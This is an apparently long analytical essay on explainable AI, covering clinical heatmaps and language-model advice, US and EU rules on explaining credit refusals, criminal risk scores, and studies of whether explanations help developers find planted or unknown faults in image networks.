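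Whether a heatmap highlights the lesion does not establish whether it describes the network accurately. A heatmap that misses the lesion won't help a radiologist find it, however. To learn whether the network or the heatmap is at fault, a developer has to cover the lesion in the image with realistic healthy tissue and check whether the prediction changes.

### Wrong advice and faulty reasons

Many people hope that an explanation will warn a clinician when the AI is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. The 94 participants, 54 of them students, first judged the images without AI feedback, then saw a heatmap, and then the AI's diagnosis.

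| Accuracy | Alone | With heatmap | With diagnosis too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Everyone, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The improvement when the AI was right was statistically significant, but the declines when it was wrong weren't. The heatmaps did significantly lower accuracy on examinations that showed an injury or other abnormality. Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, which probably helps explain the low scores.

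Randomised comparisons provide clearer evidence. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), Sümer, Huber and colleagues asked 31 geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from facial photographs. When the AI was wrong, heatmaps made little difference to accuracy, which fell by 21.3 percentage points among those who saw only the AI's prediction and by 20.5 among those who also saw heatmaps. Confidence fell slightly more in the heatmap group, as it should when the AI is wrong.

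In a much larger trial, published in JAMA in 2023, clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 were assigned to see explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model, and explanations didn't prevent the harm. Better-looking explanations may not solve this. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that researchers had designed by hand didn't reduce 92 radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions when reading mammograms.

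An explanation can also do harm when the advice is good, if it raises clinicians' confidence without making their decisions more accurate. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. Their doses differed from those of three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw a list of the factors behind it. The further improvement with the list wasn't statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with the list.

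In ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the list with a faulty one, made by shuffling the factors and their contributions, but left the AI's recommended dose unchanged. The benefit, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. Ten cases are too few to show how large the effect is, but clinicians evidently read these lists and act on them.

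That makes it important for the lists to be faithful, but He and colleagues produced them in a way that puts this at risk. They started from a relative of SHAP that also scores pairs of factors, then added penalties for contradicting medical knowledge. For one patient, the nurses had halved the lunchtime insulin the day before and his blood sugar had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the penalty, the explanation showed it raising the dose. But the model hadn't changed, so if it had lowered the dose for that reason, the new explanation hid a mistake that a doctor might have caught. Specialists judged 74.3% of items on the revised lists fully correct, up from 52.5%, but this shows only that the lists became more plausible, and they may have become less faithful as a result.

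### Advice from language models

A language model can argue for its advice, and doctors may ignore the argument or follow it too readily. Stanford HAI's *AI can improve medical diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases based on real patients. Those with only conventional resources had a median score of 74, those who could also use GPT-4 scored 76, and GPT-4 alone scored about 92. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a stronger model won't help much if doctors can't tell when to accept its advice.

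The reasons in the text can help with that even if they aren't a faithful account of the model. Suppose a model advises stopping a drug because the patient's potassium is dangerously high. The doctor can check the potassium result and the guideline. If both support the advice, it is sound whether or not the potassium result influenced the model. If the result is from last year, she has found an error without needing to know how the model works.

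As in the hint experiments, the model's written explanation may leave out something that influenced the advice, such as a colleague's note suggesting pneumonia. The hospital can test for this before deployment by deleting such suggestions from sample notes and running the model again.

Asking for the arguments both for and against a diagnosis seems worthwhile. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of ten clinicians whose accuracy improved when they were given both. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment also accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers when they read both sides.

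### Validation or explanation

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. They warned against requiring explanations and recommended thorough validation instead, including tests on data from other hospitals. The experiments on wrong advice mostly support them, since explanations have rarely helped clinicians reject a bad prediction. By contrast, if validation shows that a model misses a third of small fractures, a hospital can tell its staff to look for them.

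The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal errors that validation can miss. *Mask of Truth* notes that models which rely on irrelevant parts of an image can test well but do badly on data from elsewhere. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray on which their network wrongly reported a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. All the heatmaps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. This shortcut might well have raised the network's score on more X-rays from the same hospital, just as relying on asthma would have raised the model's score in the pneumonia case, where asthma appeared to lower the risk.

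In both examples, someone was examining the model rather than using it to treat a patient. A developer who sees the chest tube in an explanation can collect X-rays of healed lungs with tubes still in place and measure how often the model fails, but a doctor with two minutes to see a patient can't. Explanations therefore seem most useful before a hospital adopts a model, to help decide what the validation should include.

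Ud Din and colleagues write that regulators increasingly mandate explainability as a safety measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) summarises requirements that are broader than explainability. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can monitor them and intervene. The US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices include one on how well the human and AI perform as a team. The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, emphasises transparency, managing risks throughout a system's life, and involving qualified professionals.

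A heatmap alone is weak evidence that a doctor can intervene effectively. A manufacturer could provide much better evidence by running a trial like the neurosurgeons', which separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of the explanation. The trial would need to include enough cases where the model is wrong. Such trials are still uncommon. Only 86 of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed compared people working alone with people using AI.

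### What to use for each task

For images, a patch-based model is a good first choice when the finding is local and the model is as accurate as an ordinary network on the hospital's own scans. Its map shows exactly which regions raised the score, so a radiologist can discount a prediction that comes from a tube or a marker. When diagnosis depends on the whole image, named concepts such as anatomical landmarks are more promising than a Grad-CAM heatmap, but developers need to test them for leakage. If only a heatmap is available, the radiologist should form her own opinion first and treat a bright region as somewhere to look again.

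For risk scores calculated from patient records, a scorecard or additive model is usually better than a black box with a SHAP list. With either of these models, a doctor who learns that a blood test belongs to another patient can correct it and see how and why the score changes. Where a black box is clearly more accurate, a SHAP list can still prompt someone to check the values that contributed most to the score. But the list is a poor way to judge whether the score is right, because the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, as the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* points out.

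For advice from language models, the most useful format is a short list of claims, each linked to an entry in the patient's chart or a passage in a guideline. Software can check that each linked source exists and that any numbers match it. The doctor then has to judge whether the evidence supports the advice and whether any relevant evidence is missing.

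## Credit and other decisions about individuals

A refused loan applicant can't examine the bank's model the way a doctor who doubts an explanation can re-examine a patient, so she depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her.

### What US lenders must state

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify a consumer of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and it isn't enough to say that she missed the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal policies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes these rules in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

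The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore be faithful even when they are implausible. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to state it, whether or not the applicant can see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help.

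Under the commentary, a lender that buys a credit score also can't just pass on the key factors behind that score, because they don't give the lender's own reasons for refusing. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy, even if a SHAP list for its scoring model ranks other factors higher. If an employee reviews an application with a borderline score and refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

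### From a scorecard to two different letters

A lender with a scorecard can select its reasons in four steps:

1. Look up the applicant's points for each factor.
2. Calculate the average points for each factor in a comparison group.
3. Subtract her points from those averages.
4. State the factors with the largest shortfalls.

Under the commentary, the comparison group for step 2 can be either all applicants or only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable. On the invented card below, more points are better, and the pass mark is 170.

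| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 45 | 50 | 5 | 80 | 35 |
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Recent inquiries | 35 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 130 | 175 | 45 | 220 | 90 |

Suppose the bank's letter gives the applicant two reasons for its decision. If the bank compares her with people who narrowly passed, the main reason is utilisation, followed by length of history. If it compares her with all applicants, the main reason is her payment record, followed by utilisation. The main reason changes because many people who narrowly passed had also missed payments, so her record is normal for that group. The bank could defend either letter under the commentary.

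The choice could cost her the loan. Suppose the missed payments in her file belong to someone else, and a clean record earns 90 points. Correcting the error would raise her total to 175, enough to pass, but the first letter gives her no reason to check her payment record. The letter is also an unreliable guide to improving her score. If she raised both of the factors it names to the average for applicants who narrowly passed, she would have 165 points and the bank would refuse her again.

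Shanklin and colleagues prefer the baseline near the cut-off, which is sensible for a comparison, but here it hides the most useful fact in her file. With different numbers, the wider group could hide it instead. A bank can guard against both outcomes by also checking which single corrections would have reversed the refusal and telling her about any that the ranking left out.

### Turning SHAP values into reasons

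On this card, SHAP produces the same numbers. When a model just adds up points, a factor's SHAP score with marginal averaging is her points minus the average points in the background. With all applicants as the background, her scores are −35, −30, −15 and −10. With those who just passed, they are −5, −25, −10 and −5. SHAP therefore extends a method that the commentary already accepts to models that have no separate points for each factor. For one of these models, the lender would:

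1. Choose a background group and a way of averaging over it.
2. Calculate SHAP scores for the refused application.
3. Set aside the scores that helped the applicant.
4. Combine related inputs under reasons that she can understand.
5. State the reasons with the largest combined scores.

Lenders have a legal reason to prefer marginal averaging in step 1, because it attributes none of the model's output to factors the model never uses. Conditional averaging can, and a lender that names such a factor breaks the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored.

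Combining related columns (step 4) can change the top reason. Suppose three columns about card balances score −10, −9 and −8, and a missed payment scores −20. The missed payment ranks first if every column is listed separately, but the balances rank first once they are combined, with a total of −27. The result can also depend on whether the lender sets aside helpful scores (step 3) before or after combining columns. If two related columns score −15 and +13, a lender that combines them first gets −2 and will probably leave them out of the letter, while one that first sets aside the +13 will report the −15.

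These choices are hard to keep track of in a large model. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month* describes CFPB examinations of car lenders. Some of the lenders' scoring models had more than a thousand input variables, and the examiners found that lenders hadn't validated that their way of selecting reasons was accurate.

A lender could validate it by taking a sample of refusals, correcting one factor at a time to a realistic value, and counting how often a factor missing from the letter would have reversed the decision. The lender should also repeat the SHAP calculation, since the results of Hwang and colleagues suggest that drawing a new background sample for each letter could change the stated reason by chance.

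Both of the commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own score, so it isn't clear what "substantially similar" means for a model whose factors interact. In the earlier loan example, a letter giving the top two SHAP reasons would leave out utilisation, although lowering it alone would have got the applicant her loan. A lawyer could reasonably argue either that this letter follows an accepted method or that it omits a principal reason.

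### Which guidance is in force

The CFPB once gave more specific guidance on refusals based on complex algorithms, in Circular 2022-03. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the bureau said that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons didn't accurately describe why they had refused someone.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the decision isn't necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, because Regulation B and its commentary don't depend on the circulars. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

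Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, which holds lenders fully responsible for giving specific reasons even when their models are uninterpretable. No official source confirms that this circular exists. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page doesn't list it, but that is only weak evidence against it because the page doesn't cover all of the bureau's guidance. Liput's description would also fit the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. A lender would be unwise to cite Circular 2026-03 before finding the document, but it has to follow the accuracy rule either way.

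### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". A Vienna court saw clear signs that what she was told was false, because the information showed very good credit standing, while the assessment had rated her not creditworthy.

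In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. The main purpose is to let the person express their point of view and contest the decision.

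CK must be able to tell which of her data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna judges could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court permits this kind of explanation, which is close to a counterfactual one, but doesn't require it.

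An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to get much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court's ruling doesn't make any of this a standard requirement. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

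CK had reason to be suspicious because she was refused despite a good rating. She couldn't have detected a subtler falsehood, such as the company telling her that two factors counted equally when one had three times the weight of the other. A regulator with access to the model could test that claim by changing each factor by the same amount on a common scale and comparing the effects on the score, but CK would have had to trust the company.

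### Article 86 and other new rules

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, someone adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system has a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply when an employee makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right often doesn't. However, the Article 86 right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many of those used in employment and education.

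It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new application date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and only certain duties and categories of system have later dates.

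Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have applied since August 2026, because it is in the chapter on enforcement, not the one on high-risk systems. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so one could argue that its right to an explanation has no effect until the rules for those systems apply. As of December 2026, the GDPR gives an applicant in the EU a much firmer basis for requesting an explanation, provided that the decision was fully automated.

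From 1 January 2027, Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that include loan servicing and debt collection in their definition of financial services. Access to all the data would have helped the applicant whose file contained someone else's missed payments, even if her letter didn't mention them. But if all the data is correct, seeing it doesn't tell an applicant which entries affected the decision.

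Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers how federally regulated banks and insurers manage the risks of their models. It may lead a bank to test its explanations more carefully, but it doesn't give a refused applicant a right to be told why.

### Accuracy, contesting and trying again

The applicant with 130 points might want to know the true reasons, to have a mistake corrected, or to pass next time. These aims have different legal standing. Regulation B explicitly requires accurate reasons, and the GDPR right exists mainly so that people can contest decisions. Neither requires the lender to give her a plan for her next application. Here is how three kinds of explanation would serve her:

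| Explanation | Accuracy of the reasons | Contesting the refusal | Guidance for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorecard and her points | Exact | She can correct an entry and recalculate her total | Shows every change that would be enough, while the card stays in use |
| Reasons based on SHAP | Accurate only as a comparison with the chosen group | Suggests entries to check but may omit the wrong one | Weak, since the letter needn't give a direction or an amount |
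| A counterfactual | Exact for one changed application | Helps mainly if it changes the disputed entry | Usually the clearest, if the change is feasible and the model stays the same |

The card is the best of the three when a bank discloses it. The applicant can do the sums herself, so she doesn't depend on the bank's choice of comparison group. She can see that either a clean payment record or utilisation below 30%, which earns 65 points, would bring her to 175. The ruling against complex formulas should still allow a four-line card, as long as the bank explains it in plain language. But banks may want to keep their cards secret, and then she gets only the selected reasons, even if the model is readable.

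A counterfactual would probably satisfy a court in a case like CK's, but it isn't a safe substitute for stated reasons in the United States. If the bank tells the applicant only that utilisation below 30% would have got her the loan, it leaves out her payment record, which is a principal reason when she is compared with all applicants. A US lender could send both the reasons, to meet Regulation B, and the counterfactual, to give her something to act on. It should also state how long it will honour the advice.

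### Form and purpose

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination and partly so that refused applicants would learn where they fell short. A letter can meet the formal requirements without doing much for either purpose. For example, a letter might list "Credit utilisation; length of credit history" as the reasons. These are specific, name factors that the model scored, and come from an accepted method. But the applicant doesn't learn how much either factor counted or that a better payment record would have been enough to reverse the decision.

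Several of the 2026 papers discussed earlier support this criticism. Shanklin and colleagues consider it essential to specify how an explanation should be read, and the letter doesn't do this for its list. The theorems of Günther and colleagues imply that the list may prove nothing about her next application. *Beyond Explanation* adds the legal objection that information alone doesn't give her a remedy.

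A letter is even less suited to exposing discrimination. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a bank refuses someone because of her rental history and tells her so, the reason is accurate, but it can't show her whether the bank's use of rental records excludes one group far more often than another. Finding that out requires comparing decisions across thousands of applicants.

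Lenders reply that they need rules they can follow. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) pointed out that Circular 2023-03 seemed to require more detail than the bureau's own model forms. Under the circular, a lender that relied on someone's purchases was expected to disclose details such as the location of the business, while the model form allowed reasons as general as a poor record of paying on time. The complaint about inconsistent guidance is fair, but it is less convincing as a defence of vague letters, since the regulation itself requires specific reasons.

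The commentary suggests another defence, that brevity helps the reader. An applicant who gets forty reasons may well ignore them all. Liput, who runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, recommends that lenders document how they turn the model's output into reasons, so that fair-lending reviewers can check the reasoning independently. The letter could then stay short. That seems sensible, because reviewers, unlike applicants, can query the model. This arrangement works only if someone does the checking, and the car lenders' failure to validate their reasons suggests we can't assume that.

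The bank could make the letter much more useful by adding a few lines that name the comparison group, give the direction of each factor, and describe one change that would have led to approval. All of this is easy to compute for an additive scorecard. For a black box, the bank would need to run the changed application through the model and check that the application describes a person who could exist.

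### Criminal risk scores

Readable models are especially competitive in criminal justice, where the short CORELS rule list was about as accurate as the commercial COMPAS score. Legal protection is weaker there, though. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, with warnings about their limits, even though the company behind COMPAS kept the calculation secret.

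The five-line scorecard described earlier shows what a defendant gains from seeing the model. If one of the 22-year-old's three prior arrests belongs to someone else, his score stays at 2, because he still has at least two. If two belong to someone else, his score falls to 1 and his predicted risk drops from 73.1% to 50%. His lawyer can work this out in court and decide which records are worth disputing.

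The card is less helpful as guidance for the defendant, since he can't change his age or undo an arrest. It also predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. A judge can see from the card exactly why the defendant scored 2, but needs other evidence to estimate how likely he is to commit a crime.

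## Science and model debugging

Scientists and developers, unlike refused loan applicants, can usually test an explanation themselves. A developer who suspects that an X-ray network relies on a hospital's tag can change the tag and rerun the network. A scientist using the same network to learn about a disease can run that test too, but she also needs evidence about patients, because the test shows only how the network behaves.

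### From the model to the world

A small example shows why Oh and Jin don't think an accurate model and a faithful explanation are enough to show how the world works. Suppose the growth of algae in a lake equals twice the phosphorus plus the nitrogen, in suitable units. Both nutrients come from the same fertiliser, so every lake in a survey contains equal amounts of them. A network trained on the survey uses only phosphorus and predicts that growth equals three times the phosphorus.

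| Water | Phosphorus | Nitrogen | Actual growth | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed lake | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Surveyed lake | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Tank with extra nitrogen | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tank with extra phosphorus | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The network's predictions are correct for every surveyed lake, and an explanation that attributes them entirely to phosphorus is fully faithful to the network. But a scientist who reads the explanation as a finding about lakes will conclude that nitrogen has no effect and will overestimate the effect of phosphorus by half. Surveying more lakes won't correct her mistake if they all receive the same fertiliser.

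Oh and Jin describe a similar case from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), in which networks detected a viral infection in chest X-rays partly from the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped distinguish them. The problem was exposed when the networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

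Reliance on patient positioning could be harder to catch, because some aspects of positioning had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both of that study's datasets. A network that used posture instead of signs of disease could pass validation on both. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the problem, but researchers might never come across one. They would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

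Oh and Jin go further and claim that the gap remains even if the model agrees with the world on every possible input. They are right about mechanisms. Two calculators can both multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up answers in a table, so knowing how one works doesn't show how the other does. But the claim seems too strong about effects. If a model correctly predicted growth for any amounts of the two nutrients researchers put in the tanks, a faithful explanation of it would show the true effect of each nutrient, though not how algae use them. Oh and Jin could fairly reply that this knowledge came from the tanks, where researchers set the nutrients independently, and not from the explanation.

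The argument also applies to models that people can read. A published formula that multiplies phosphorus by three would mislead the scientist just as badly, and the readable asthma term could have misled a hospital in the same way.

### Evidence that would support the claim

An experiment is the most direct remedy. Adding nitrogen alone to a tank raises growth by 1, while the network predicts no change.

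When researchers can't run an experiment, a causal design may help. Suppose a town builds a treatment plant that removes phosphorus from its lake but leaves the nitrogen. Researchers can compare the change in algae growth there with the change in similar lakes over the same years. If phosphorus falls by 1 and growth falls by 2 relative to those lakes, the network's figure of 3 is wrong. The comparison works only if nothing else that affects algae changed at that lake then.

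Comparing many equally good models (the Rashomon set) takes less work but gives weaker evidence. The formulas "three times the phosphorus" and "three times the nitrogen" fit the survey perfectly, as does the true formula. An analyst who finds all three is warned that the survey can't separate the nutrients' effects. If the models had all relied on the same nutrient, that would have been some reassurance, but they could all still be wrong. For example, if nobody had measured nitrogen, every accurate model would have relied on phosphorus.

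Scientists can also build causal assumptions into a model, for example by forcing it to use both nutrients. A faithful explanation will then present both as important, but as Oh and Jin point out, that claim came from the modeller, so it needs its own evidence.

Explanations can still be useful to scientists. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided that something outside the model, such as existing theory or a possible experiment, makes the suggestion worth taking seriously. This condition is fairly easy to meet, and the phosphorus explanation meets it.

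### Trial criteria that seemed to have no effect

Cancer trials admit only patients who meet certain criteria, and strict criteria slow recruitment. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021), Liu and colleagues used a program called Trial Pathfinder to emulate completed lung cancer trials from the health records of 61,094 patients. The program selects the patients who meet a given set of criteria and calculates a hazard ratio, which is the death rate on one treatment divided by the death rate on the comparison treatment. A ratio below 1 means the death rate was lower on the first treatment.

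*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a criterion's Shapley value here is its average effect on the hazard ratio over all combinations of the other criteria. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the study's researchers took values close to zero to indicate "eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio".

That doesn't follow, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Here is an invented trial with two criteria:

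| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Blood test only | 0.74 |
| Age limit only | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.84 |

Adding the blood test lowers the ratio by 0.06 when there is no age limit and raises it by 0.06 when there is one. These effects cancel, so the test's Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping the test from a trial that uses both criteria would lower the ratio from 0.84 to 0.78. A criterion with a Shapley value of zero can therefore still affect the ratio, even though the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't strictly cover criteria that are only on or off.

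The remedy is to run the program with and without the criterion. Liu and colleagues effectively did this for their overall proposal. When they relaxed the criteria, the pool of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio changed by only 0.05 on average. (Of two later summaries, *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the ratio fell, and *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* reports that it rose.) So the case for relaxing the criteria together is stronger than the case that any particular one had no effect.

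Even a direct calculation describes past patients, whose doctors chose their treatments. If doctors gave a new drug mainly to the fitter patients among those with poor blood tests, the records would make the drug look better for that group than it is. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* also suggests that doctors may pick trial participants with a better outlook whatever the criteria are, so a trial with relaxed criteria might not enrol the patients that the emulation assumed. A trial that admits patients with poor blood tests and assigns their treatment at random would provide much better evidence.

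### Finding a fault people already suspect

The aim of debugging is to learn about the model itself, so researchers can test explanations by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the explanations help people find it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted feature to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the class associated with that feature, and as sound if no planted feature did this for more than 10%.

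They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group about possible false clues but not the other. The table gives median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

| Explanation | Faulty, warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Sound, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
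| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

TCAV measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is slightly harsh, since unwarned people who saw heatmaps or TCAV results rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, though its rating of 3 probably wouldn't stop anyone from using it. In the earlier *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), people with heatmaps also failed to convincingly reject a model whose training photographs showed every dog in front of bamboo, although they rejected models with other faults.

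In practice, someone who already suspects the tag hardly needs an explanation. She can paste it onto other images, as the researchers did.

She should do this even if a heatmap highlights the tag, because heatmaps often highlight it even when the model doesn't rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of the dog photographs with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Plain gradients scored 0.71 for similarity when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't.

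In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The first group of networks had an AUC of 0.92, which fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, so they clearly relied on it. Yet for all three groups, the watermarked area of a test image received about twice the average importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained at most 3% of the variation in importance.

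Some of that importance may be faithful, since a network can react to a mark that doesn't help it. The networks that had never seen the watermark did somewhat worse on images that included it. But Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values instead of bright ones. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but for two of the methods the watermark went from above-average to below-average importance in all three groups. A developer who sees a watermark highlighted therefore has a reason to test whether the network relies on it, but can't yet conclude that it does.

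### Finding a fault nobody has named

Explanations could help most with unknown faults, since nobody can test directly for a fault they haven't thought of. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image network, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". They tested nine methods that generate or search for images likely to set off the wrong answer, and asked 100 people per method to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best methods, but no method led them to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image.

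A plain display of a model's outputs can help users nearly as much as a sophisticated explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to judge which of five attributes mattered to a network that classified drawings of two imaginary animals. One group saw only a grid of images sorted by the network's output. The table shows the share of correct judgments, where guessing would give 50%.

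| Shown to participants | All attributes | Colour (mattered) | Background (didn't matter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Grid of outputs | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid could easily be due to chance. Counterfactuals helped people find the planted colour bias, but they also caused more false alarms about the background, which changed slightly in the generated images. Finding the bias is worth the extra false alarms if the developer will test each suspicion.

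Both experiments gave people a list of candidates, which they wouldn't have when debugging a real model. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find.

More recent work on medical images groups a network's internal concepts or looks for typical patterns of reasoning. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) exposed a planted timestamp and planted static noise this way. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found a fault that nobody had planted. One of the top concepts a model used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often a developer would find such a fault.

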